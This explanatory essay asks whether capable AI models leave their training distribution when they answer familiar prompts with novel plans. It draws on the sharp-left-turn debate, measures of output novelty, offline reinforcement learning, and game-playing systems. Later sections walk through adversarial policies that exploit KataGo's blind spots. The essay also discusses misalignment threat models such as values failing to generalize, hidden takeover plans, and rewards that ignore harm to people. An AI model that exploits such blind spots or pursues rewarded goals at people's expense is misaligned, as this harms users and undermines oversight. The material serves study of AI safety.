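# Novel plans and outputs from familiar prompts: is a capable AI model operating off-distribution?

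## The argument from broad training data and the reply about novel outputs

A large language model answers a request by generating text piece by piece. The most capable models now answer some ordinary requests with proofs, code and plans that nobody had written before. AI safety researchers disagree about what this means for a model's values (its settled tendencies in what it will do, refuse to do and treat as worth doing). Some point out that the training text covers nearly everything people write about, so a user can hardly give the model anything new. Others reply that the model's own output may be new even when the prompt is familiar.

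### How training works

Developers build a model in stages, the largest of which is pretraining. They gather an enormous amount of text, including books, web pages, code, court rulings and forum arguments, and the model predicts each next word or fragment of a word by assigning a probability to every candidate. Its error score, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct one. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to reduce the loss. The result is the base model, which can continue a recipe or a legal brief but doesn't reliably answer questions.

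Training on examples comes next. People or other models write requests with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers by the same guessing procedure. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces several answers of its own. A scoring procedure gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The reward may come from a program that runs the model's code, or from a second model that predicts how people would rate the answer.

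Suppose a delivery company trains a model to plan its van rounds. Pretraining gives it general knowledge of streets, vans and customer complaints. The company then shows it a few thousand rounds that good dispatchers drew up, all of which give drivers their breaks and take parcels to the right door. Finally, the model draws up its own rounds, and the company simulates them and rewards parcels delivered per hour. A distribution here is how often each kind of case turns up, and distribution shift is a difference in that pattern between training and use. In the textbook case, a flood closes half the bridges and the model faces requests unlike any it had before. But the model might also respond to the usual request, to plan tomorrow's round, by proposing that two vans meet halfway, swap loads, and leave some parcels with a customer who lives near the meeting point. The plan is new even though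 the request is familiar, and none of the dispatchers' examples bears on whether it is fair to that customer.

### The analogy with human evolution

Worries about AI and distribution shift often start from an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favors inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the spread of an individual's genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. But it gave people hunger, a sweet tooth and sexual desire rather than a wish for fitness. In the environment where those drives formed, they led to surviving children often enough. Now that people have soft drinks and contraception, they can satisfy the same drives in ways that don't increase their fitness.

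Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, concluded from this that capabilities generalize further than alignment. To generalize is to work on cases outside the training set, and alignment is the fit between what an AI system pursues and what its developers want. Soares expects some future system to master fields like physics and bioengineering without specific training for its best feats, much as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineers. He expects its good conduct to fail at the same moment, and calls the event a "sharp left turn". He argues that systems trained on very different tasks will learn the same principles of accurate thinking, because those principles rest on a simple logical structure. In his view, a system's goals can vary independently of its thinking ability, and nothing comparable draws them toward what its developers want.

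This is hard to test, as Soares more or less admits. He discounts in advance the fact that models learn to answer moral questions as well as other questions, and he concedes that people who doubt him now are likely to keep doubting until it is too late.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) replied that the human leap had causes peculiar to evolution. Other animals learn a great deal in a lifetime, but they pass on only their genes, so what they learned is lost when they die. Humans pass on part of what they learn through culture. Pope roughly estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns outlives it, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. So the leap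 came from getting around a bottleneck that AI developers don't face, since they put most of their computing into one long training run and keep what it produces.

Pope has a separate answer to the misfiring drives. Each person learns afresh in a world that already contains ice cream, rather than learning in the ancestral environment and then moving to a modern city. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore, in his phrase, different "training runs", and the difference between them tells us little about how one finished model behaves when its inputs change. That seems a good answer for ice cream, but it fits the inventor of the condom less well, because that person had not grown up with condoms.

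Pope concludes from this that forecasters should not cite evolution when they predict the pace of AI development, even as an illustration. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, called this "quite a leap", because the same standard would rule out nearly every argument from comparable cases. He is probably right about the standard, but his objection only supports using evolution as an illustration, which doesn't show how likely any outcome is.

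Pope also argued directly that alignment methods survive jumps in capability. He checked eight such methods against eleven recent technical advances, including better optimizers and more efficient ways to spread training over many machines, and expected no catastrophic conflict between any pair. But a new optimizer changes how developers train a model. The list barely covers what Pope and Soares disagree about, which is what happens when a model gains abilities that earlier models lacked.

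### Why broad training data looks reassuring

There is also a positive argument for optimism that does not depend on biology. Pretraining text covers nearly every subject people discuss, including moral ones, so a user's request will resemble something in it. Models tend to behave the same way in use as in training when the inputs are similar. A model that behaves well in training should therefore rarely meet a request that makes it behave badly.

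A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of this dispute, said the training text probably includes millions of personal anecdotes with other people's reactions to them, case law, thousands of philosophy books, and long debates over how AIs should act. The commenter argued that this is a far more detailed specification of what people want than hunger and a sweet tooth.

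Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that natural selection could not have aimed human motives at genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model, by contrast, acquires concepts like honesty and helpfulness before developers start to shape its conduct. Carlsmith grants that a system can have a concept without caring about it, but he thinks acquiring the concept early makes it more likely to structure the system's motives. He adds that good behavior in current models already extends fairly well to inputs that differ somewhat from the training data, and he criticizes pessimists for counting the bad surprises but not the good ones. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives to turn down chances at power.

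Experiments give some support to the idea that pretraining text shapes a model's behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that mixing extra synthetic documents about well-behaved AI into pretraining cut a model's misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made behavior worse. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

How much that matters in a finished model is disputed. A passage on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats pretraining as a minority influence on alignment and gives much more weight to the later stages of training. If so, the thing to measure is the much smaller set of situations in which developers corrected or rewarded the model's conduct, rather than the breadth of the pretraining text. *Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026) proposes widening that set. It also objects to treating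 "out of distribution" as a yes-or-no matter, because how well a model handles a case depends on how far out the case lies and in which direction.

Even if the optimists are right at every step so far, their argument is only about requests, and a familiar prompt does not guarantee a familiar answer. A common request to prove a lemma or plan a delivery round can lead to a text with no counterpart in the training data. It helps to distinguish input novelty, where the prompt or situation is unlike those in training, from output novelty, where the answer is unlike those in some stated comparison set.

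Modest evidence suggests that output novelty depends more on the model than on the prompt. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) counts a text as novel when it is good and avoids long word sequences from the training data. Larger models and later training reliably raised the score, while changes to the prompt had much less effect. Unseen word sequences are a limited kind of novelty, though, because a newly worded sentence can describe a very old plan.

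Byrnes, who shares Pope's distrust of the evolution analogy but not his optimism, comes closest to explaining why a new answer should matter for values. When people developed science and technology, the new knowledge and options amounted to what he calls a "self-generated distribution shift", because people's own thinking, rather than an outside force, changed their surroundings. Byrnes has in mind systems that keep making discoveries and building on them. A new proof written in response to a single request is a much smaller departure, and it is an open question whether his argument applies to a case that small.

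Martin Randall raised a fair question about this reply in a forum comment, asking why answers should be further out of distribution than prompts. No prompt to GPT-5 existed before GPT-5 did, so every prompt is already a little out of distribution. People also adapt their prompts to their own purposes, while the model's responses, Randall argued, are under pressure only to stay in distribution. That is about right for a base model. It is less true after reinforcement learning, which rewards results, because an answer can earn reward without resembling anything in the training text.

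### Three positions

Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher who teaches the fast.ai courses, holds that language models cannot usefully leave their training distribution. In a podcast interview in March 2026, he allowed that they are very good at combining known things, and that there are so many combinations that nobody knows where they end. Beyond them, he said, a model abruptly becomes stupid, much as a curve fitted to a set of points can veer wildly past the last point. One of his examples was a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run) that the model Claude wrote in the Rust language. Howard called it a translation of existing compilers. He noted that it repeats a design choice from one of them that the compiler's creator now regrets and says nobody else had copied.

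If Howard is right, much of the worry about novel plans goes away, since a plan from outside the distribution would usually be bad and fail. But once "inside" includes anything that could be assembled from everything people have written, it is hard to say what remains outside, and concluding after each failure that the model must have left the distribution predicts nothing. His view would gain support if correct answers always had close relatives in the training text, if quality dropped steeply with distance from those relatives, or if reinforcement learning only made answers the base model already gave more frequent. A proof that depends on a step without precedent would count against it. Howard was speaking in early 2026, and there is a good deal of newer mathematics against which to test his view.

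Other people accept that models produce useful new things and expect the models' values to carry over to those new things. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues this partly on the grounds that current models are not clever enough to hide a plot in their written reasoning, and that nobody has caught one plotting to take over the world. It acknowledges the objection that these models may behave well only because a takeover attempt would fail. Beren Millidge's argument that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about also supports this view.

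*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that added a stage of training after pretraining and before the usual examples of good conduct. In this stage, models were trained on synthetic documents discussing their specification, a written account of how a model should behave. Two models that then received identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents. An optimist can take this as proof that developers have some control over how values extend to new cases, while a pessimist can take it as proof that the same examples are compatible with more than one set of values. Better evidence for the optimist would be a series of tests in which a model answers an ordinary request with a method nobody foresaw and still respects limits that it learned on quite different cases.

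The third view is that a model's abilities carry over to new situations but its values may not. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay from the company Goodfire AI, attributes this gap to differences in how errors get corrected. If flawed data left a model with the habit of starting every logarithm with the digit 2, its code would eventually fail or its calculations about a bridge would contradict each other, and the model would find the fault. If training in kindness also slightly rewarded making users dependent on the model, that habit would never make a calculation come out wrong, so whether the model dropped it would depend on its other goals. The essay compares this to how people try to calm their adrenaline before a math test but don't try to cure themselves of using condoms. The essay's case rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and part of it concerns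 flaws that would also be present on familiar tasks.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports the kind of result this view predicts. Training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI changed a model's behavior on tests close to the training material. The gap between the two versions closed on tests further from that material, and on realistic chat and agent tests the choice of documents made no substantial difference. This result is hard to reconcile with the large effect in *Alignment Pretraining*, and the fading of a good influence is less serious than a bad one taking over. The pessimists would have stronger evidence if a model behaved well while using familiar methods but stopped behaving well when it found an unfamiliar method for the same kind of request.

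## What it means for an output to be off-distribution

To test whether a model's values persist when it uses an unfamiliar method, we need to define what makes a method unfamiliar. Let x be what a model receives and y be what it produces. The distribution p(x) describes how often each x occurs, and input shift is a change in p(x) between training and use. The distribution p(y given x) assigns a probability to every possible reply to a particular request. An output is novel when its probability is low under a distribution of this second kind, so a claim of novelty is meaningful only if the distribution is specified. In the delivery example, the flood changes p(x), whereas the plan in which two vans meet and swap loads is a rare y in reply to the company's most common x.

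When safety researchers call something off-distribution, they usually mean an input. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut traces many failures to distribution shift, a change in the system's environment. For example, a robot might learn to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and later find a vase there. Its training data don't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. But suppose a laptop had always stood at the end of the counter, and one day the robot saves a trip by resting the hot jug on the lid. The training data don't show whether that is acceptable either, although nothing in the room has changed. Plaut proposes that systems recognize unfamiliar or uncertain situations and ask for help. That would work here only if the robot also recognized that its own action was unfamiliar.

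### Three reference distributions

The most obvious comparison for an answer is human text. Nobody can compute its probabilities, so researchers search a corpus (a large collection of documents) for something similar. The base model's outputs are easier to compare with because the model assigns a probability to any text, even text nobody has written. If a model has gone through reinforcement learning, its answers can also be compared with those it sampled and was scored on during that training. Late in training, these may look unlike both human writing and the base model's output.

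Suppose no dispatcher ever wrote down a delivery round in which vans swap loads, and the base model proposes one about once in a thousand tries. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for parcels delivered per hour in the company's simulator. Swaps increase deliveries, and by the end of training 600 of every 1,000 sampled rounds include one. When the finished model proposes a swap, the plan is new relative to human text, rare among the base model's outputs, and common among the outputs sampled during reinforcement learning. How often real training changes a model this much is an empirical question.

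Two people who disagree about whether this plan is off-distribution may therefore both be right. The 600 in 1,000 is little reassurance about values, though, because the simulator scored those rounds for speed, and nobody scored their effect on the customer whose hallway fills up with other people's parcels.

Even with a named reference distribution, it is hard in practice to tell what falls outside it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes truly out-of-distribution data as hard to define for models with such vast training sets. Its experiments therefore start with a toy case, in which a model trained only on simple machine-written stories with essentially no typos is given input that contains them. A commenter on *Broadening the training set for alignment* had spent a couple of years asking researchers how to tell what is in or out of distribution for a language model, and still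 knew of no good way.

### Why new wording proves little

Low probability is a poor test of novelty because every long text passes it. Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose a model's uncertainty averages 2 nats per token, as if it chose each time among about seven equally likely candidates. Over 200 tokens, that adds up to 400 nats. The passage then has about e^400 typical versions, which is more than 10^173, and each one, however dull, has a probability of about e^-400.

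In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) use a standard measure of the effective number of texts a model might write, the exponential of its total uncertainty. They found that the later stages of training cut the effective number of choices per token by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. But even 1.2 choices per token would allow about 7 × 10^15 versions of a 200-token text. The Pile, a well-known training corpus, contains 334 billion tokens and therefore at most that many 200-token passages. A model's exact wording will therefore almost always be new unless it copies.

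A better test adds up the probabilities of all the answers that share some feature, such as every wording of every round in which vans swap loads. If the total under the base model is one in a thousand, 1,000 samples have about a 63% chance of including at least one swap. If it is one in a billion, they will almost certainly include none. Counting samples also avoids the problem that, strictly speaking, no text lies outside a language model's support, because the model gives every token a nonzero probability. The drawback is that someone has to decide which answers count as the same plan.

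### Extrapolation in high dimensions

A geometric definition of leaving the training data is also too easy to satisfy. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) says that a model interpolates when a new example falls inside the convex hull of its training examples, and extrapolates otherwise. On a flat surface, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. With many dimensions, nearly all new points fall outside the hull. For points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions, a new point will almost surely fall outside unless the number of training points exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 10^13 at 100 dimensions. Real images behave similarly. Using only 30 of the 512 dimensions in which a trained network represented pictures from the ImageNet collection, about 1% of test images fell inside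 the hull.

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that working models extrapolate all the time, and that whether a point lies inside or outside the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will do on it. This undercuts the argument that a model cannot produce a new proof because models only interpolate. But the new points in the theorem come from exactly the same distribution as the old ones, a case that *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also singles out. A point can therefore lie outside the hull without being off-distribution, and a model's success on such points is weak evidence of how it will do on plans that its training made very unlikely.

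Measuring how far an output lies from the training data seems more useful than asking whether it crosses a boundary. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images fall outside the hull of the training data by a significant but limited amount. Some mathematical results also bear on Jeremy Howard's picture of a fitted curve veering off past its last point. *Into the danger zone* (2026) shows that for certain smooth functions of one variable, stable predictions beyond the data are much less accurate than predictions inside it. For certain functions of infinitely many variables, the loss of accuracy can be much smaller. Nobody has shown that a language model computes a function of that sort, so the result weakens Howard's analogy without refuting his conclusion.

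### Four levels of novelty and how researchers measure them

An answer can be new in its wording, its individual steps, its overall strategy or its effects on the world. The van plan has new wording, but so do nearly all answers. Its steps are old, since people have long driven to meeting points and left parcels with neighbors. The strategy of combining them may be new, and the effect may be too, if forty strangers now come to one customer's door every evening. A standard plan could also have effects nobody has seen before if every delivery company in a city carried it out at once.

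Most measurements of novelty concern wording. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, checked which token sequences in a model's text also appeared in its training corpus. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, 93% of ten-token sequences were new, compared with 98% in human text written after the corpus was compiled. Some of the copying was boilerplate, including a software license that appears in the corpus about 45,000 times. Because the study looked for exact matches, it counted paraphrases as new. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) estimates how much of a text one could rebuild from snippets already on the web, counting similar passages as well as identical ones.

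Nonsense also counts as new. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers judge expressions in human and machine prose. In about 91% of their ratings of the quarter with the most unusual word sequences, the writers did not find the expression creative. One example was GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". A quarter of the expressions that the writers did find creative used more predictable wording than average. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* accounts for nonsense by taking the harmonic mean of originality and quality, so a low score on either lowers the result. This probably explains why larger models looked more novel in that paper but less novel in the work of Merrill and colleagues.

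Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compare meanings rather than matching words. They search the whole training corpus for the passage closest in meaning to the model's output, then divide the similarity score by the typical score for fresh human writing. By this measure, the small SmolLM models reuse training material over longer stretches than word matching had suggested. The models also wrote more novel text when they had 1,000 tokens of a human document to continue than when they started from nothing. This qualifies the earlier evidence that prompts matter little, which came from varying prompt style. The method still has trouble detecting individual novel steps. A proof that is conventional except for one decisive line would probably score as very similar to other proofs.

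A few newer measures come closer to measuring strategy. *GENIE* (2026) compares a new story with an explicit reference set of 3,404 stories by 21 models. It scores features such as plot, setting and style separately, by comparing answers to questions about each. Paraphrasing a story leaves its scores about the same. But the scores measure how a story differs from other models' stories, and a plot that no model used could still be an old one. *StructSim* (2026) breaks design ideas down into purposes, mechanisms and implementations. A language model asked directly which ideas were novel chose a rather different set, which people did not rate as more novel. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), model judges mostly gave research ideas middling scores and tended to find something new in them even when nothing was.

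The reference can also be narrow. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes measures of how far an idea departs from the text of its own prompt. An idea familiar to everyone in a field would score high if the prompt didn't mention it. None of these measures captures an output's effects, because those depend on facts outside the text.

### Unfamiliar states and unfamiliar actions

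Offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns only from fixed records, has more precise terms for this. A state is the situation the system is in, and an action is what it does there. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is what it writes next. A model that responds to an ordinary request with an unprecedented plan is in a familiar state but taking an unfamiliar action.

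Unfamiliar actions cause trouble even when every state is familiar. Many of these systems learn a value estimate, Q(s, a), which predicts the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Training pushes each estimate toward a target:

target = immediate reward + γ × the highest Q available in the next state

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose the records for the next state show a driver braking, worth 5, and slowing down, worth 6. Nobody ever swerved, so the network's value for swerving is a guess, say 40. The formula uses the highest value, so with γ at 0.99, the future part of the target becomes 39.6 instead of 5.94, and the error then spreads to the states that lead there. This can happen even if the guesses aren't too high on average, because taking the maximum selects the ones that are too high.

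Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this problem "extrapolation error" and showed it in a simulated hopping robot. They trained two systems simultaneously with the same algorithm and data. One chose the actions that generated the data, while the other could only learn from the results, and it did much worse in every trial. Even when the data came entirely from an expert, the learner soon began choosing actions the expert never took, because it overestimated their value. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, found that adding more records did not fix the problem. Their system was losing reward while its value estimates were enormous.

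*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes unfamiliar states from unfamiliar actions by when they cause problems. Unfamiliar states cause errors once the system is in use, but they don't affect offline training, which looks up values only in recorded states. Unfamiliar actions distort the training itself, and a system that can produce an overvalued action will learn to produce it.

Language models usually avoid the purest form of this problem because they try new answers during reinforcement learning and receive scores for them. Fujimoto and colleagues note that such trials correct an overestimate. A test suite that runs the model's code provides such a trial. A reward model may not, since its score for an unprecedented answer can be another untested estimate.

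Kumar and colleagues also distinguish staying close to the recorded behavior from staying within its support. If the records come from someone who acted almost at random, a system that stays close to them will act almost at random too, while one that stays within their support may always choose the best action that appeared often enough. Similarly, a language model could stay within its base model's support while usually giving an answer that the base model gives one time in a thousand.

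### How output becomes input

A language model produces each token from the prompt and everything it has written so far, so its output becomes part of its input. If the first step of a plan is strange, the model has to write the next step from a context that may never have appeared in its training, even though the request was familiar.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows how this could add up. Suppose a system imitates an expert and errs with probability ε in the situations it trained on. Over H steps, its expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to H²ε, because one mistake may put it in an unfamiliar situation, where it may keep making more. If it also receives correct answers for the situations its own actions lead to, the growth falls to Hε. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, ignoring constants, the totals are 100 mistakes and one mistake respectively. Pretraining resembles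 the imitation case. Reinforcement learning is closer to the second case because the model practices continuing from its own earlier output, though it receives scores there rather than correct answers.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether models are sensitive to their own earlier output. They gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked for a running total, one word at a time. They then rewrote the history so that it contained a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors a model saw in what looked like its own past answers, the more new ones it made at turn 100. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reasoned before answering were not. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) repeats this finding in its review of the work. The experiment shows that earlier output affects later output, but not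 that novelty makes later output worse, because the inserted steps were mistakes rather than correct but unusual steps. Yang and colleagues found that a model's choices usually narrow as it writes, and that inserting unexpected text widens them again. An unusual first step by the model might also widen them.

When a model acts as well as writes, its output can also change its later inputs by changing the world. If the company adopts the van plan, the customer with the crowded hallway may phone to complain, and the next day's request will include the complaint. One new plan can therefore change p(x) within a day, so Byrnes's self-generated distribution shift does not require a scientific revolution.

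## Game-playing systems that found moves people did not play

Outputs also become inputs in the board game Go, because each move changes the position that both players face next. The players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player removes a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Go is useful here because researchers can estimate how likely people are to play each move. A position offers at most 361 points for a stone, so a network trained on expert games can assign a probability to every move.

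### How AlphaGo chose a move

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that combined two neural networks with a search. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, and the value network estimates who will win from a given position. According to Google DeepMind, the developers first showed AlphaGo thousands of expert games to teach it how people play, then had it play against versions of itself and learn from its mistakes.

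The search follows a line of moves and replies until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. It estimates who is winning there and adds the estimate to the record of every move along the line. It does this many thousands of times, and at each step it takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average estimate for the move so far, and P is the probability that the policy network gives it. N is the number of trials made from this position, n is the number of trials of this move, and c is a constant. After the search, AlphaGo plays the move it tried most often.

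The formula lets a good move overcome a low P. Suppose c is 1 and the search has run 10,000 trials. A natural move with a probability of 30% has had 3,000 of them, so the second part of its score is about 0.01. A move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has had none, and the second part of its score is also 0.01. If Q is the same for both moves, the rare one is now due for its first trial. If that trial goes well, its Q rises and the search keeps returning to the move.

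### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul. On move 37 of the second game it put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where experts at the time would hardly have considered playing. The move surprised Lee and the commentators. Google wrote after the match that, based on its data, there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing it. Lee said he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind.

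A later page from Google DeepMind gives Move 37 a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used" but doesn't say by whom. The figure is the estimated probability that a human would play the move. AlphaGo selected it after searching. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that the move's estimated value must have been very high to outweigh such a low human probability. The essay also notes that the search samples some moves at random, so the same trained system might not have chosen Move 37 every time.

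One in 10,000 is also less remarkable than it sounds. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2, so by the measure used earlier for text, the move is about as improbable as five ordinary tokens. Early in a game there are more than 300 legal moves, and experts would almost never play most of them. Google gave the same odds for a move a human played, Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which won him that game. AlphaGo responded badly to it, and Aja Huang, one of its developers, said a few months later that the team had fixed the weakness. So an improbable move can be brilliant, and it can also lead to positions that the opponent misjudges.

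### Learning without human games

DeepMind's next system, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one design could learn all three games. Such a system starts with the rules and an untrained network, and plays itself, using search to choose moves. Training then adjusts the policy toward the moves that search rated highly and the value estimate toward the actual results. Search improves on the network's initial move choices, so learning to imitate the search makes the network stronger, which makes the next round of search stronger too.

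In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second while the conventional program Stockfish examined 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero was still the stronger player, so it must have been much better at choosing which positions to examine.

Self-play can make a move routine even if people rarely play it, much as training in the delivery company's simulator made the van swaps routine. Once the search starts selecting the move, training raises its probability in the policy. The next generation of the system tries it right away, and thousands of games continue from it, so the system also practices the positions that follow.

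Human players already knew much of what AlphaZero found. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's internal representations, although the network had never seen a human game. This is some evidence for Soares's view that systems with very different training will arrive at the same principles of accurate thinking. But AlphaZero and human players also had the same objective and played under the same rules, which could explain the overlap.

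### What an exact rule for winning settles

The rules of Go determine who has won any finished game, even one unlike any that people have played, and a short program can apply them. AlphaZero's training rewards only the result, so a strange move becomes more or less common depending on whether it wins games, and nobody has to judge whether it was in the spirit of Go.

The rules also fix the list of possible actions. Even the most original move in Go places a stone on an empty point. A Go program cannot discover that it might win by bribing the referee, and its moves affect nothing outside the game. Games are therefore good evidence that training can produce excellent moves, even in ordinary positions, that humans were very unlikely to play. Jeremy Howard's claim that quality collapses outside the training data was about language models, and it clearly isn't true of every learning system that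 can try things and see the results. Games don't show whether learned values survive when a model finds an unfamiliar method, because a system like AlphaZero had no promises to keep or customers to treat fairly.

Even in Go, the exact rule may differ from what players mean by winning. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go system. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. Their first version left a few hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory and waited for it to pass. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them. Under the computer rules that KataGo's developers had used in training, the stones kept the territory from counting for KataGo, so it lost when both sides passed. This method won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search,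 but became less effective once KataGo searched even a little.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether the system's chess contained ideas that people lacked and could learn. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with several worse lines from its search. They then looked for a direction v in the network's internal activity that told the two apart:

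minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the lists of numbers that the network computes at step t of the chosen line and of a worse line. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, favors a direction that uses few of those numbers. For plans meant to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Each direction is a candidate concept, and the researchers can find other positions that illustrate it.

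The researchers then applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games and kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The second filter measures novelty relative to strong human play as the network represents it, so a concept could pass even if someone had already thought of it.

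Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. Each player tried about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then tried about four new puzzles per concept. Nobody told the players what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
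| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since the sample is tiny and the lesson may just have encouraged the players to look for odd moves. A comparison group that studied equally odd moves unrelated to the concepts would have helped to show whether the players had learned the concepts. Another limitation is that a puzzle counted as solved when the player's answer agreed with AlphaZero's.

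In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to provoke a pawn move by Black, then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. Provoking a weakness is an old idea. The novelty was that the pawn move let White later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose.

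The earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), offers some guesses about why AlphaZero plays this way. People learn rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, which guide the moves they consider. AlphaZero did not learn these rules from people. People also like to finish a won game quickly, before they tire and make a mistake, but AlphaZero's training did not penalize slow wins. When the reward leaves out a preference that people have, the system may not act on it. This is harmless in chess but could cause problems in a delivery round.

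### How weak play beats KataGo

After the passing trick, Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a rule against passing too early and trained a new opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent's network started from random settings and learned only from its own moves. It was trained with about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. The opponent was still a weak Go player, and amateurs beat it.

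*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes how the attack works. The opponent builds a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it. The opponent then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones and eventually captures the whole ring. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't take them. For most of the game, its value network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. More search helped a little, but KataGo still lost 72% of games when searching ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

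A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving KataGo nine free stones, and a human professional with that lead would almost never lose.

KataGo's objective was still to win under an exact rule, but its estimate of who was winning was wrong in an unusual kind of position. Training against true results corrects an estimate only in positions that the training games reach. In self-play, both sides misjudge the same positions, so neither gains much by steering toward them. The difficulty is an unfamiliar position rather than an unfamiliar move, though KataGo's own moves help to build the ring. These win rates don't measure how often such failures happen by accident, because someone with an ordinary request isn't spending thousands of hours of computing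 to trip a model up.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the self-play games, 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The original opponent soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defense and two others against newly trained opponents:

- Against a KataGo network from May 2024, after more than a year of the extra training, a new opponent won 56% of games with a larger ring, even with KataGo examining 65,536 positions per move. Another opponent beat a December 2023 version by a different method, in which KataGo pointlessly gave away two stones.
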